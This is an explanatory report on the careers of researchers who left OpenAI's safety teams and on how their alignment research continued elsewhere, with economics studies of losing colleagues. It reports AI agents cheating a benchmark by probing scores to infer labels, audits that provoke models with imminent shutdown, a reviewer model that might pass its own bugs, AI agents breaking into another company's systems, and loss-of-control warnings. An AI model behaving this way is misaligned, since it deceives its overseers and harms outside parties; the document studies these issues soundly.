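Five of the 20 left OpenAI for work outside the companies that build models. As one would expect, most of them had worked on policy or governance, which doesn't require AI chips.

Kokotajlo became one of the most prominent of those who left OpenAI. In leaving, he also gave up on a strategy. He told Goldman that the plan in 2022 had been for AI companies to evaluate the long-term risks of AGI and commit voluntarily to act if a model crossed a dangerous threshold. Lawmakers could then use those commitments as a template. He called OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047, the California bill on the most powerful models, "a betrayal of the plan", and he and Saunders wrote to the bill's sponsor that the company's complaints did not seem to be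 in good faith. After leaving, he could argue for a law instead of helping to draft commitments that OpenAI was free to abandon.

He was still making that kind of argument two years later. In September 2026, NPR's *Anthropic researcher resigns amid AI safety concerns* (Pfeiffer and Huo, 2026) quoted him on how AI might take control from people. He said that once AI systems are smart enough and control enough data centers, factories and weapons, a loss of control "cannot be recovered from". NPR described him as influential in the AI safety community.

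Brundage had wanted independence so he could publish more freely, and he used it to disagree with Altman. Obsolete reported that Brundage argued for cooperating with China on AI safety and warned that a "zero-sum mentality" would make companies more likely to cut corners. It would have been hard for him to campaign for this as an OpenAI employee while Altman favored competition.

When OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, Adler quickly noticed that the company had dropped a promise about testing fine-tuned models. As a former safety researcher, he knew which promises mattered, though anyone could have compared the two documents. His knowledge becomes less useful as OpenAI changes its methods, because he can no longer see how the company works from day to day.

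Ngo planned to do mostly independent research. Campbell testified about OpenAI at the Musk trial, but her later work has not been traced. Nor has that of Saunders and O'Keefe, who between them had experience in technical safety research and governance.

Aschenbrenner, who started a hedge fund, is the one clear case of someone leaving research for finance. He had worked on the weak-to-strong paper and helped create Superalignment's $10 million grant program, but that experience is of little use to a fund. His interest in where AI is heading is more useful, because an investor can profit from a good forecast of AI progress whether or not the technology turns out to be safe.

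### Government

In April 2026 the US Commerce Department chose Burns, a former member of one of the closed teams, to run its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates the most advanced AI models. He held the post for less than a week. The job had much in common with the Preparedness team's work, and it was one of the few outside the companies that would have given him official access to frontier models.

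Accounts differ on how far Burns got. According to the Washington Post, as excerpted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), he started on a Monday and the White House pushed him out on Thursday. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) reported instead that the department picked someone else while Burns was still "in the onboarding process". Both versions could be true, since new employees often spend their first week on forms and training. A department official thanked him for his willingness to serve and said only that the department had decided to go in another direction.

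The Post's anonymous sources said the reason was that Burns had worked for Anthropic. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* explained that the administration was in a legal battle with the company, which had told the Pentagon that it could not use Anthropic's models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Burns would also have had a conflict of interest, because he would have overseen tests of models made by a company he had only just left. But the sources described a concern about Anthropic's fight with the administration, and governments usually handle such conflicts by having the official step aside from particular decisions.

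The department replaced Burns with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science and then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a nonprofit research organization. Fall later resigned too, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. Anthropic was the most common choice for alignment researchers who left OpenAI in 2024, and going there ruled out government work for Burns two years later.

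Other former OpenAI researchers have had longer careers in government, but they left the company before Superalignment existed. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. In April 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, made him its head of AI safety. FedScoop's *Commerce adds five members to AI Safety Institute leadership* described him as the former head of OpenAI's language model alignment team. He was appointed in the same month that Kokotajlo quit and OpenAI's dismissal of Aschenbrenner became public, so he could easily be mistaken for one of the people who left in 2024.

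Christiano held the post until 2026, through the change of administration, which suggests that having worked at an AI company did not in itself disqualify someone from it. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) reports that he again leads the Alignment Research Center and still advises CAISI. He also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and on its Safety and Security Committee, which governs safety practices across OpenAI. He returned five years after resigning, with more formal authority over the company's safety decisions than most of those who left in 2024 had while working there.

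Geoffrey Irving, who also left OpenAI well before 2024, became chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, originally the AI Safety Institute. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) called him the institute's former chief scientist in October 2026, when he wrote in Time that he put the chance of human extinction from smarter-than-human AI at around 50%. Burns and colleagues had cited 2018 papers by both Irving and Christiano as early theoretical work on supervising superhuman AI. The two men's government roles show that research from OpenAI's first years reached public institutions, but they are not evidence that the people who left in 2024 also moved into government.

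### How much safety talent moved into capabilities work

Of the 20 people who left, 11 have later work that is known well enough to classify. Between 9% and 55% of those 11 do capabilities work, depending on how it is defined. The possible range for all 20 is wider, because anywhere from none to all of the other nine may have gone into capabilities.

| What counts as capabilities work | Who counts | Share of the 11 | Possible range for all 20 |
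|---|---|---|---|
| A documented contribution to a model's abilities | Izmailov | 9% | 5–50% |
| The same, plus any job at Thinking Machines | Also Schulman and Weng | 27% | 15–60% |
| The same, plus any job at SSI | Also Sutskever | 36% | 20–65% |
| Any job at a company that builds general AI models | Also Leike and Kirchner | 55% | 30–75% |

SSI is the hardest to classify. Its founder describes safety as the reason for the company, and if SSI held back its product until it had solved a safety problem, it would be doing what Superalignment's members had asked of OpenAI. But solving that problem presumably requires SSI to build very powerful AI. Most of the leading labs also started with promises about safety, so a mission statement is weak evidence. Published papers or a released model would help outsiders judge, but as of January 2026 SSI had offered almost nothing of the kind.

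Thinking Machines is easier to call a capabilities company, since its known research is about training models well. The label fits some of its employees less well, since Weng and Schulman had both led safety work and might be doing so again. Tinker also has uses in alignment, because weak-to-strong experiments are based on fine-tuning, and an academic could use such a tool to run one on an open model.

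Under the broadest definition, Leike counts as a loss to safety, though few people would call him one, since he left OpenAI to get back to alignment research. The definition still has some merit, because alignment research has improved products before. Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Wiblin called a key technique that made ChatGPT possible. Goldman credited researchers who worried about future AGI with some of the most effective ways to control present-day models. Someone who thinks no company should be building such systems would therefore see little difference between an alignment job at Anthropic and any other job there.

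For individuals, the evidence supports only the lowest figure. Even Izmailov had switched from alignment to reasoning while still at OpenAI, so his departure did not cause the change. Aleksander Madry and Joaquin Quiñonero Candela also moved from Preparedness to other work inside the company, so no count of people who left includes them.

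## Which research continued, and where

On May 28, 2024, two weeks after resigning from OpenAI, Jan Leike announced that he had joined Anthropic to "continue the superalignment mission". He said his new team would work on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization and automated alignment research, all of which were part of OpenAI's Superalignment plan. Lazzaro thought the job sounded almost identical to his old one (*AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*, 2024). OpenAI said it was integrating superalignment across its research (*Former OpenAI safety lead joins rival firm Anthropic*, Silicon Republic, 2024).

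Both companies claimed to be continuing the same work. Readers can check this against papers, which list the researchers and cite the earlier results they used.

### Leike's team at Anthropic

Leike became co-leader of Anthropic's Alignment Science team and kept the central idea of Superalignment. In *Alignment is not solved*, a January 2026 essay, he argued that researchers only need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, rather than align superintelligence themselves. *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), which OpenAI published before it formed the Superalignment team, had already set the goal of an aligned AI system that could help solve all other alignment problems. Leike had developed that approach, so the plan he took to Anthropic was largely his own.

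The 2023 plan also called for automatic searches of a model's behavior for problems. Anthropic now does this through automated auditing, in which one AI agent puts the model in a difficult situation, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to make it misbehave. A second model grades the result. Leike called this "very imperfect" but the best measure of alignment his team had. By that measure, Anthropic's models improved greatly between May and November 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was about level with Anthropic's best.

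Scalable oversight has gone less well. The team spent much of 2025 on "hard fuzzy tasks", which have no clear right answer, and Leike wrote that it had not made much progress. He didn't know why, but his best guess was that reasoning doesn't help with the fuzzy tasks for which the team had labels, so the team's techniques had nothing to improve. Alignment research is a hard fuzzy task, so this is a problem for the whole plan, although Leike thought AI could still automate the parts that researchers know how to measure.

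### Weak-to-strong generalization

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., June 2025) takes up the problem that weak-to-strong generalization was meant to solve. Leike and Collin Burns, who both worked on the original weak-to-strong paper, are co-authors. The paper also shows that Burns did alignment research at Anthropic, which his job title had left unclear.

The old method trained a strong model on a weak model's labels. The new one, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), has no supervisor. It searches for a set of labels that makes sense to the strong model itself, using this score:

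Score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

To measure mutual predictability, the researchers hide one example's label, show the model all the other examples with their labels, and record the probability it assigns to the hidden label. They repeat this for every example and add up the logarithms of the probabilities. The weight α sets how much this sum counts relative to the penalty for contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same math problem as correct. Without that penalty, giving every example the same label could score well.

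ICM starts with about eight random labels and adds examples one at a time, fixing contradictions as it goes. It keeps a new label if the score rises, and sometimes if the score falls, so that early mistakes don't trap the search.

On tests of truthfulness and mathematical correctness, models trained on these labels did as well as models trained on the correct answers. ICM was 80% accurate at guessing which of two blog posts a man had written, compared with an estimated 60% for human annotators. The results seemed too good to be true, so the researchers repeated the experiments on files with the answers removed, and one co-author replicated the results with different code.

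They also used ICM to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, another Anthropic reward model scored this assistant about the same as one trained with human labels. The ICM-trained assistant did better on chat and safety and worse on math and coding. This was progress on reward modeling, which mattered most to companies and had been the weakest area for the original weak-to-strong method.

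ICM can only bring out concepts that a model already has. The researchers showed this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than chance on them. Some of what people want from AI may be equally hard to guess. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), a theoretical paper, points out that the supervision in such methods comes from the model's initial training. The same worry applied to the 2023 experiments, because GPT-4 had probably read human answers to many of the test tasks.

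ICM is a new method for the old problem, but it is related to OpenAI's confidence loss, which gave the student model's own predictions a weight of up to 0.75. ICM relies on the model's predictions entirely. Wen and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Burns, written before the Superalignment team existed, for the idea that models already contain concepts such as truthfulness. Burns had brought some of the same ideas to OpenAI before he took them to Anthropic.

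Academics stayed closer to the original setup. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites more than a dozen papers on the subject, covering image models, debate and mathematical theory. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested OpenAI's techniques on Amazon reviews that differed from the training data. The table gives the share of the performance gap that each method recovered. RAVEN, the paper's own method, learns from three weak models at once.

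| Weak and strong models | Plain training | OpenAI's confidence loss | RAVEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 and 8 billion parameters | 11% | 0.5% | 75% |
| Qwen, 0.5 and 7 billion parameters | 30% | 18% | 86% |
| Qwen, 0.5 and 14 billion parameters | 50% | 48% | 54% |

The confidence loss, which had produced the best results in 2023, did worse than plain training in all three cases. The percentages exaggerate the differences because the gaps were small, only about four percentage points of accuracy for the Llama models. Still, the result suggests that OpenAI's best technique was less general than it first appeared. Another of the original problems has also persisted. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) found larger gains when the two models were close in size, which offers little reassurance about supervising a superintelligence far more capable than its supervisor.

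### Automated alignment researchers

In April 2026, Leike's team combined two of its subjects by asking AI agents to improve weak-to-strong training. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, used the same measure as the original 2023 paper, the performance gap recovered, and included that paper's basic method among its baselines. Leike and Jan Kirchner co-wrote both papers.

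Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods on public data about which chatbot answers people prefer. Their best result recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem in parallel for five days, or 800 agent-hours, sharing findings in a forum. The agents recovered 97%, at a cost of about $18,000. They did better when the researchers gave each one a different broad direction, because otherwise they soon converged on a few ideas.

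The 97% is probably too high. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see their score each time, so they were in effect tuning their methods to the test. They also cheated. In some cases they changed one answer and checked whether the score went up to work out the correct label. On a math test they noticed that the most common answer was often right, and chose that answer instead of learning from the weak model. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks.

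When the researchers tested two of the agents' ideas on new tasks, one worked for both math and coding and the other only for math. They also tried one of the best ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, but the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. They suspected their own setup was the problem. The difficulty a listener raised with Burns in 2023 also remains, because the agents improved only with a scoring program that knew the right answers.

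In August 2026, Anthropic presented its next study as building on this one. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents ten known problems, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours, training small open models of about 2 to 7 billion parameters. Their best methods closed part of the gap to a perfect score, from 26% for flattery to 96% for reward hacking, which means exploiting a flawed measure of success.

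Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours to develop each one. On average, the agents overtook the best human ideas after six hours. But unlike the people, the agents could test and revise their ideas, more than a hundred times on most problems. The researchers monitored 1,601 of the agents' attempts and excluded the 2.4% in which they detected cheating.

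The paper cites Leike and Sutskever's 2023 announcement, and its agents come closer than any other public work to the automated researcher they described. Chen and colleagues chose problems with good benchmarks and did not attempt harder kinds of tasks, naming scalable oversight as an example. The agents have therefore automated only the part of alignment research that is easiest to check, whereas the Superalignment team had hoped to automate the rest as well.

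### AI critics at OpenAI

The research on AI critics stayed at OpenAI and became part of a product. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes an AI reviewer for Codex, the company's coding system. Maja Trębacz had also worked on CriticGPT, the team's 2024 model for finding bugs, and is the only person named as an author on both projects. According to the post, CriticGPT shaped the reviewer's methods but "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice".

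CriticGPT reviewed short pieces of code, while the new reviewer can read a company's whole codebase and run programs to check suspected bugs. False alarms were one of CriticGPT's weaknesses. OpenAI trained the new reviewer to raise fewer of them, even if that meant missing some bugs, reasoning that programmers will turn off a tool that wastes their time.

The code reviewer is the most widely used work descended from the Superalignment team's research. By October 2025, it was handling more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside users. In a talk, Trębacz (2025) said it also checked every proposed change inside OpenAI. When it commented on an internal change, the programmer revised the code 52.7% of the time.

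The purpose has narrowed. The team wanted critics that could help people judge work they couldn't check alone, and bugs were a convenient first case, but most users of the Codex reviewer just want better code. Trębacz and colleagues still regard the reviewer as a form of oversight. They watch especially for the risk that, because the same underlying model writes and reviews the code, it might learn to let its own mistakes through. They had seen no sign of this but conceded they had no clean way to measure it.

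### Interpretability

Leo Gao and Bowen Baker, two of the weak-to-strong researchers not confirmed to have left OpenAI, were still publishing from there in November 2025. In 2024, the team had tried to untangle the activity of a finished model, GPT-4. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), they instead trained new models that were less tangled from the start.

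A language model's weights are the numbers that determine how strongly its parts affect each other. The researchers forced nearly all of them to zero, leaving as few as one in a thousand nonzero, so each part had only a few connections. They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to end a piece of text. For each task, they removed every part of the model that wasn't needed. The remaining "circuit" was about 16 times smaller than the one in an ordinary model of equal ability.

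The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and nine connections. One part detects an opening quotation mark, another records whether it is single or double, and a later one copies that information to the end of the text. A second circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by taking an average over the text. The researchers predicted, as few interpretability papers do, how the model would fail: long lists would dilute the average and cause the model to make mistakes. Their test confirmed this.

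Sparse models take a lot of compute to train for what they can do, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match frontier models. They also had trouble keeping the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. To partly address these problems, they trained "bridges" that translate between an ordinary model and a sparse one. Each bridge is a kind of sparse autoencoder, so the new method still uses the tool from the 2024 paper.

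OpenAI kept its GPT-4 autoencoders private in 2024, but it released the sparse models and circuits, and others have used them. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) is a follow-up funded by Pivotal Research. According to a critique it cites, the circuits may be "interpretable yet unfaithful", meaning that people can understand them but the model may not really work that way. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) also cites OpenAI's paper.

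### From readiness advice to outside audits

Miles Brundage, who led AGI Readiness, co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in 2025 and launched it publicly in January 2026. According to Fortune (2026), AVERI believes AI companies should not assess their own work. It develops standards and tools and plans a few pilot audits, but it does not plan to become a large auditing firm.

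*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four levels of audit. At the lower levels, auditors rely mostly on what a company tells them and can judge only a particular system. At the highest, they could rule out serious deception by the company. The paper recommends the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The first matches the best current practice, and the top two are not yet feasible.

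Three of the paper's 48 authors, Brundage, Steven Adler and Cullen O'Keefe, left OpenAI in the wave of departures in 2024 and early 2025. The paper lists O'Keefe's employer as the Institute for Law and AI, so he evidently continued to work on AI policy.

In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage wrote that he hoped the institute would benefit from his practical experience at OpenAI, but he traced the idea of outside audits to his earlier research. Auditing from outside also fits his reasons for leaving OpenAI, since he had wanted to be independent and an adviser on a company's payroll can't audit it independently. AVERI passes on some of his expertise by mentoring fellows, according to MATS's *Patricia Paskov & Miles Brundage (AVERI)*.

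The Decoder reported that AVERI raised $7.5 million, some of it from AI company employees who, in Brundage's words, "know where the bodies are buried". Several AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, also offered it free credits for using their models. These credits threaten its independence less than cash would, but they still pose a small risk.

Auditing replaces only part of what AGI Readiness did. An auditor checks whether a company keeps its promises, while Brundage's old team could advise executives on which promises to make. The team had also begun a framework for describing levels of AI, which AVERI's four levels don't replace because they grade audits, not AI systems. No successor to the team's private advisory role is publicly known, and there may be none.

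### What moved, what stayed and what disappeared

Published methods moved most easily, and the one that spread furthest was a metric called performance gap recovered, which both academics and Leike's team use. The August study's measure has the same form, but it replaces the weak supervisor with an untrained model and the strong ceiling with a perfect score. OpenAI's training techniques have held up less well in later tests, which is normal in a young field.

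Tacit knowledge is harder to trace, but the author lists show that people who learned from the first project worked on its successors. Burns and Leike worked together on ICM, and Kirchner and Leike on the automated researchers. Gao, Baker and Trębacz took what they knew into new projects at OpenAI. Yining Chen, Adrien Ecoffet and Manas Joglekar, the other three weak-to-strong authors who probably stayed at OpenAI, are not listed on the interpretability paper or the code-review post.

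Expertise has split along the lines of the old subteams, with generalization at Anthropic and critic models and sparse interpretability at OpenAI. The original plan required all three together. Anthropic had its own interpretability researchers, so Gao's absence may have mattered little there. OpenAI has not published a successor to the weak-to-strong experiments, though it may have continued them privately.

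Leike's team had to rebuild its tools because it no longer had OpenAI's graded series of models related to GPT-4. For the April study, it used one pair of open models, the larger with only about eight times as many parameters as the smaller. But the team released its code, datasets and baselines, and anyone can run the same models on the same tasks, which outsiders could never do with OpenAI's original experiments.

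Researchers who joined Anthropic regained access to a frontier model, as the Claude 4 Sonnet experiment shows. It is less clear whether they regained reserved computing power. Leike's essay does not mention any share of Anthropic's chips set aside for superalignment, and most of his team's published experiments used little compute. The August study, for example, allowed each method about 30 minutes of training on one chip. Such papers show what a team can do with little compute, but not which experiments it lacked the chips to run. If a shortage of compute did keep the Superalignment team from its more ambitious ideas, as one of Kahn's sources said, those ideas may have been lost.

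Compute may matter more to alignment research now than it did in 2023. In an informal poll around November 2025, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI assistants and coding tools. If AI does a growing share of the research, a fixed reserve of compute also supplies some of the research labor.

No one at OpenAI appears to have inherited Ilya Sutskever's standing to object to a launch either. As chief scientist and a director, he could argue with Sam Altman almost as an equal. Researchers who have left can still publish papers, but they can't object in launch meetings. The board's Safety and Security Committee can delay a release, but its outside directors don't work with the models every day. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October 2026. In a statement quoted in Zvi's *The Safety Culture at the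 Labs is Broken*, he said that new rules would not be enough without a change in culture.

### The case for spreading people out

The field arguably gained from the breakup. Under one employer, the researchers would have shared the same models, managers and blind spots. A reader who replied to Leike's essay argued that science corrects itself because separate groups make different mistakes and criticize one another. The reader feared that automated research by a few closely related models would lose this protection. Having experienced researchers at several labs that use different models helps preserve it.

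Leike's team can now compare OpenAI's models with Anthropic's and has no reason to flatter OpenAI, though it does have a reason to flatter Anthropic. ICM might never have existed if Burns and Leike had not both moved to Anthropic. But much of the academic work would probably have happened even if the team had stayed together, since OpenAI released the weak-to-strong code and announced its $10 million in grants in December 2023, when the team was still intact.

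Outside scrutiny depended more directly on people leaving. Daniel Kokotajlo doesn't need a company's approval to warn the public about losing control of AI, as he did in his interview with Pfeiffer and Huo. Brundage argues for examining whole companies instead of single models, as he did with Lawfare in *Scaling Laws* (2026), a campaign that would have been awkward to lead from inside one of those companies.

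In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI labs to embed outside evaluators who would report incidents and track safety practices. He said Anthropic would do so unilaterally, and Altman said OpenAI would follow, according to NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). It is unclear how much AVERI influenced either of them.

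Outside evaluators can't replace a safety team, because they don't do its research and may have no power to stop a launch. They could still settle some of the disputes that remain after such a team is dissolved. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see a company's records of how it allocates computing power. In 2024, an auditor with that access could have established how much of the promised 20% OpenAI was delivering.

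## What studies of other research teams show about losing colleagues

Jan Leike, Collin Burns and Jan Hendrik Kirchner all worked on the weak-to-strong paper at OpenAI, and within two years of Leike's move to Anthropic they had published related research there. Nobody can observe what each would have done alone, so it is unclear whether they stayed productive because they ended up in the same place. Economists have studied the same question in much larger groups, where they can compare thousands of people who lost a colleague with thousands who didn't.

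### Why economists study deaths

People often resign because the work is going badly, so comparing a team's output before and after a resignation can give a misleading measure of the departing colleague's value. Leike left OpenAI after months of struggling for computing power. If his team's output had then fallen, the comparison would have overstated the effect of losing him, since the shortage would have slowed the others even if he had stayed.

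A sudden death avoids most of this problem, because a team's poor results are very unlikely to cause it. Economists still need to know how the survivors would have done anyway, since output changes with age and over time. They therefore find similar people whose colleagues lived, called controls, and subtract:

Effect of the death = survivors' change in output − controls' change in output

If the survivors go from ten patents to seven while the controls go from ten to eight, the death cost one patent.

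### Scientists who lost a star

In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang applied this method to American medical research. They started with 10,349 elite life scientists, chosen by measures such as funding, citations and prizes. Of these, 248 died between 1979 and 2003, at 67 or younger and while still active in research. The economists dropped 136 whose deaths colleagues could have expected. The remaining 112 had 5,267 coauthors on medical school faculties, and 96% of those coauthors had a suitable control, someone who had worked with an elite scientist who was still alive.

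After the star's death, the coauthors' output fell by about 8%, with each paper weighted by how often its journal was cited. Papers they wrote without the star fell by about 5%, so the missing joint papers explain only part of the loss. The decline took three or four years to become statistically clear, and their output did not recover.

The star's closest and most recent collaborators lost slightly more than other coauthors, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. It should have been larger if coauthors had mainly missed the star's skills on shared projects. Coauthors at the star's own institution did no worse than those elsewhere. Shared topics mattered more, and the quarter of coauthors whose research overlapped most with the star's suffered an extra loss, estimated at 12.2%. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the stars had been an irreplaceable source of ideas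 for their fields. They found no sign that coauthors had depended on a star's connections to funders, though they could not rule out other favors, such as influence with journal editors.

Most of these coauthors were not a team in the ordinary sense. On average, they had written fewer than three papers with the star, the last one nine years before the death, and many ran their own laboratories. The economists also noted that when one field shrinks after a death, another may grow, so a loss to the coauthors isn't necessarily a loss to science.

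### Inventors who lost a partner

Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, studied more ordinary partnerships. They linked US patents to tax records for 1996 to 2012 and found 4,714 inventors who had died at 60 or younger. They matched each one to a living inventor born in the same year with the same number of patent applications, then compared 14,150 co-inventors of the deceased with 13,350 co-inventors of the living matches. They didn't know the causes of death, and a long illness could have slowed a team beforehand, but the results held when they left out people who had claimed tax deductions for high medical costs.

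Eight years after the death, surviving co-inventors earned about $7,000 (4%) less a year than they otherwise would have, and their citation-weighted patents were down 15%. The declines grew gradually, probably because inventions take time and earlier joint work kept producing results for a while.

Jaravel and colleagues attributed the loss to "team-specific capital", meaning skills, experience and knowledge that are useful only within a particular collaboration. For example, people who have worked together for years know which of each other's hunches to trust, which an equally talented new partner would have to learn. The evidence for this explanation is fairly good. Coworkers at the same company who had never invented anything with the deceased lost nothing, so disruption at the company can't explain the loss. Most of the loss was also in joint work. Averaged over the years after the death,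 the survivors' patents fell by about 9%, but patents they made without the deceased fell by only about 3%.

The loss also grew steadily with the length of the relationship, with every four additional years since the pair's first joint patent adding an amount roughly equal to the average loss. Inventors surrounded by many others in their specialty found new partners faster but lost just as much. Good partnerships therefore seem to take years to build, even after an inventor has found a suitable partner.

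The two studies found different effects of working closely together, which mattered a great deal for inventors but hardly at all for the stars' coauthors. Jaravel and colleagues suggested that a star may influence people without working closely with them. If so, losing an intellectual leader differs from losing a close collaborator, and the Superalignment team lost both.

### Analysts who changed banks

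Studies of deaths can't show how people who leave would do elsewhere. *Can They Take It With Them?* (Groysberg, Lee and Nanda, 2008) followed star stock analysts on Wall Street who changed employers. A companion article, *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars* (Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria, 2004), covered 1,052 analysts at 78 investment banks from 1988 to 1996. An analyst counted as a star if *Institutional Investor* magazine, which polls professional money managers, ranked them among the best in their industry in any of those years. Analysts who moved usually kept the same industry, clients and city, so the employer was the main thing that changed.

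According to the 2004 article, 46% of the analysts did poorly in the year after they moved. Performance fell by about 20% on average and had not recovered five years later. The 2008 paper found that the size of the fall depended on the kind of move:

| Kind of move | Performance afterward |
|---|---|
| Alone | Among the sharpest declines |
| To a firm with weaker capabilities | Among the sharpest declines |
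| To an equivalent firm | Decline for two years |
| To a stronger firm | No significant decline |
| With teammates | No significant decline |

Losing access to the former employer's resources explains part of this. One analyst who had left Merrill Lynch for a smaller bank told Groysberg and colleagues about spending three days getting information that an assistant at Merrill could have obtained in under an hour. Neel Nanda was similarly frustrated by the free interpretability tools he found after leaving Anthropic.

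These analysts chose to move, so the study lacks the main advantage of the research on deaths. People may change jobs at their peak, and an analyst ranked first can only stay there or fall. A bank that hires a whole team presumably picks one that is doing well. The rankings also measure clients' opinions, which a good sales force can improve, so a lower rank doesn't always mean worse analysis. But an ordinary decline after a peak would not by itself explain why analysts who moved to stronger banks maintained their performance.

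How well a newcomer performs also depends on what they were hired to do. *Hiring Stars and Their Colleagues* (Groysberg and Lee, 2009) found that star analysts who joined a firm to start a new activity did worse in both the short and the long term.

Bankruptcy is probably the closest parallel to a company closing a team, because it breaks up working groups whose members did not all decide to leave. In *Teams and Bankruptcy*, Baghai, Silva and Ye studied US inventors whose employers went bankrupt. Those who had depended heavily on teamwork later produced fewer and less influential patents. But inventors who had worked together before were likely to move to the same new firm, and those who did became more productive. The parallel is imperfect because a bankrupt company may have no jobs left to offer its inventors, whereas OpenAI was growing quickly and offered the Superalignment team other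 jobs.

### What the studies predict for the Superalignment team

Researchers who change employers keep their talent and training but lose the benefits of familiar colleagues and their old employer's tools, unless the colleagues come too or the new employer's tools are just as good. The former Superalignment members who joined Anthropic should have lost less than those who left alone, because they could resume working together and Anthropic had its own frontier models. The benefit may be smaller than for analysts who moved with their teams, since the researchers arrived at different times and Anthropic did not hire them as a unit. If Anthropic counts as an equivalent firm, the analysts' experience suggests a dip in performance lasting about two years at most.

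The published record fits this prediction. Leike and Burns published a joint paper about six months after Burns's reported start at Anthropic, and Leike and Kirchner later worked together on automated researchers. But the record would look the same if they were just very good researchers at a well-funded lab. Anthropic also had people working on alignment when Leike arrived, which should have made his start easier than building a new line of work from nothing.

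Ilya Sutskever's move to Safe Superintelligence looks riskier by these standards, because none of his co-authors on the weak-to-strong paper is known to have joined him and the company has far less computing power than OpenAI. As a founder, however, he can choose all his colleagues.

Miles Brundage also left by himself, and no new employer could replace his working relationship with OpenAI's executives. He has since rebuilt some of his other working relationships. Two other former OpenAI employees coauthored the proposal for outside audits with him.

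If the inventor study's findings hold for the researchers who stayed at OpenAI, their joint projects with departed colleagues should have suffered most and their other work much less. OpenAI's public work roughly fits this pattern. Its interpretability research continued, but its weak-to-strong experiments, which had lost seven of their twelve authors, did not. OpenAI may equally have decided that the experiments weren't worth continuing.

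The size of the loss also depends on how long colleagues had worked together. The Superalignment team existed for only ten months, which is too short to build much team-specific capital if such capital grows as slowly as it did among inventors. But most of OpenAI's earlier alignment team had joined Superalignment, and Leike had been at the company since early 2021, so some of these working relationships were considerably older than the team.

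### Why the percentages do not carry over

The studies could detect declines as small as 8% or 15% only because they averaged over thousands of people, so we can't conclude that OpenAI's alignment research fell by the same amount. The Superalignment team published one main paper while it existed, which is too few to measure a percentage decline. Even if four researchers wrote three papers a year each, an 8% loss would be about one paper, well within normal yearly variation.

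The studies also followed people for many years in fields that change more slowly than AI. Detailed knowledge of how to run experiments on GPT-4 goes out of date quickly even if a team stays together, so a breakup destroys less of lasting value. But time spent adjusting to a new employer sets researchers back more when the field moves fast. A two-year dip in productivity would have lasted for half of the four years that the Superalignment team had given itself to solve its problem.

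Another difference is that the researchers who left OpenAI can still answer a former colleague's question or read a draft, which suggests that the studies of deaths overstate the loss. Jaravel and colleagues interviewed 14 inventors in Silicon Valley and heard that good collaborations often continue after people move to different firms. This is harder between rival AI labs, because confidentiality agreements limit what their employees can discuss. Researchers who join a company as secretive as Safe Superintelligence may contribute little to the field's public discussion.

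Computing power may be the biggest complication in applying these findings to AI labs. Azoulay and colleagues cautioned that their results might not apply in fields that rely more on expensive equipment, as frontier AI research does. A researcher who moves between labs changes both colleagues and access to compute. If the Superalignment team received only 1–2% of OpenAI's compute, a member could have lost half of their closest collaborators and still become more productive at a lab that provided more compute.

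None of the studies measured influence over a company's decisions. They measured output through papers, patents and analyst rankings, which may not capture a safety researcher's success in persuading executives to delay a launch.

### Counts of movement between AI labs

Figures on AI labs mostly describe where people go, and much less how they do afterward. Fortune (2026) reported in August on data from the firm Zeki comparing how many researchers and advanced engineers each lab hires with how many leave. At Google DeepMind, hires per departure fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. In 2025, the ratio was 3 at Meta, 5.7 at OpenAI and 22 at Anthropic. Of the people who had left DeepMind in the previous 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

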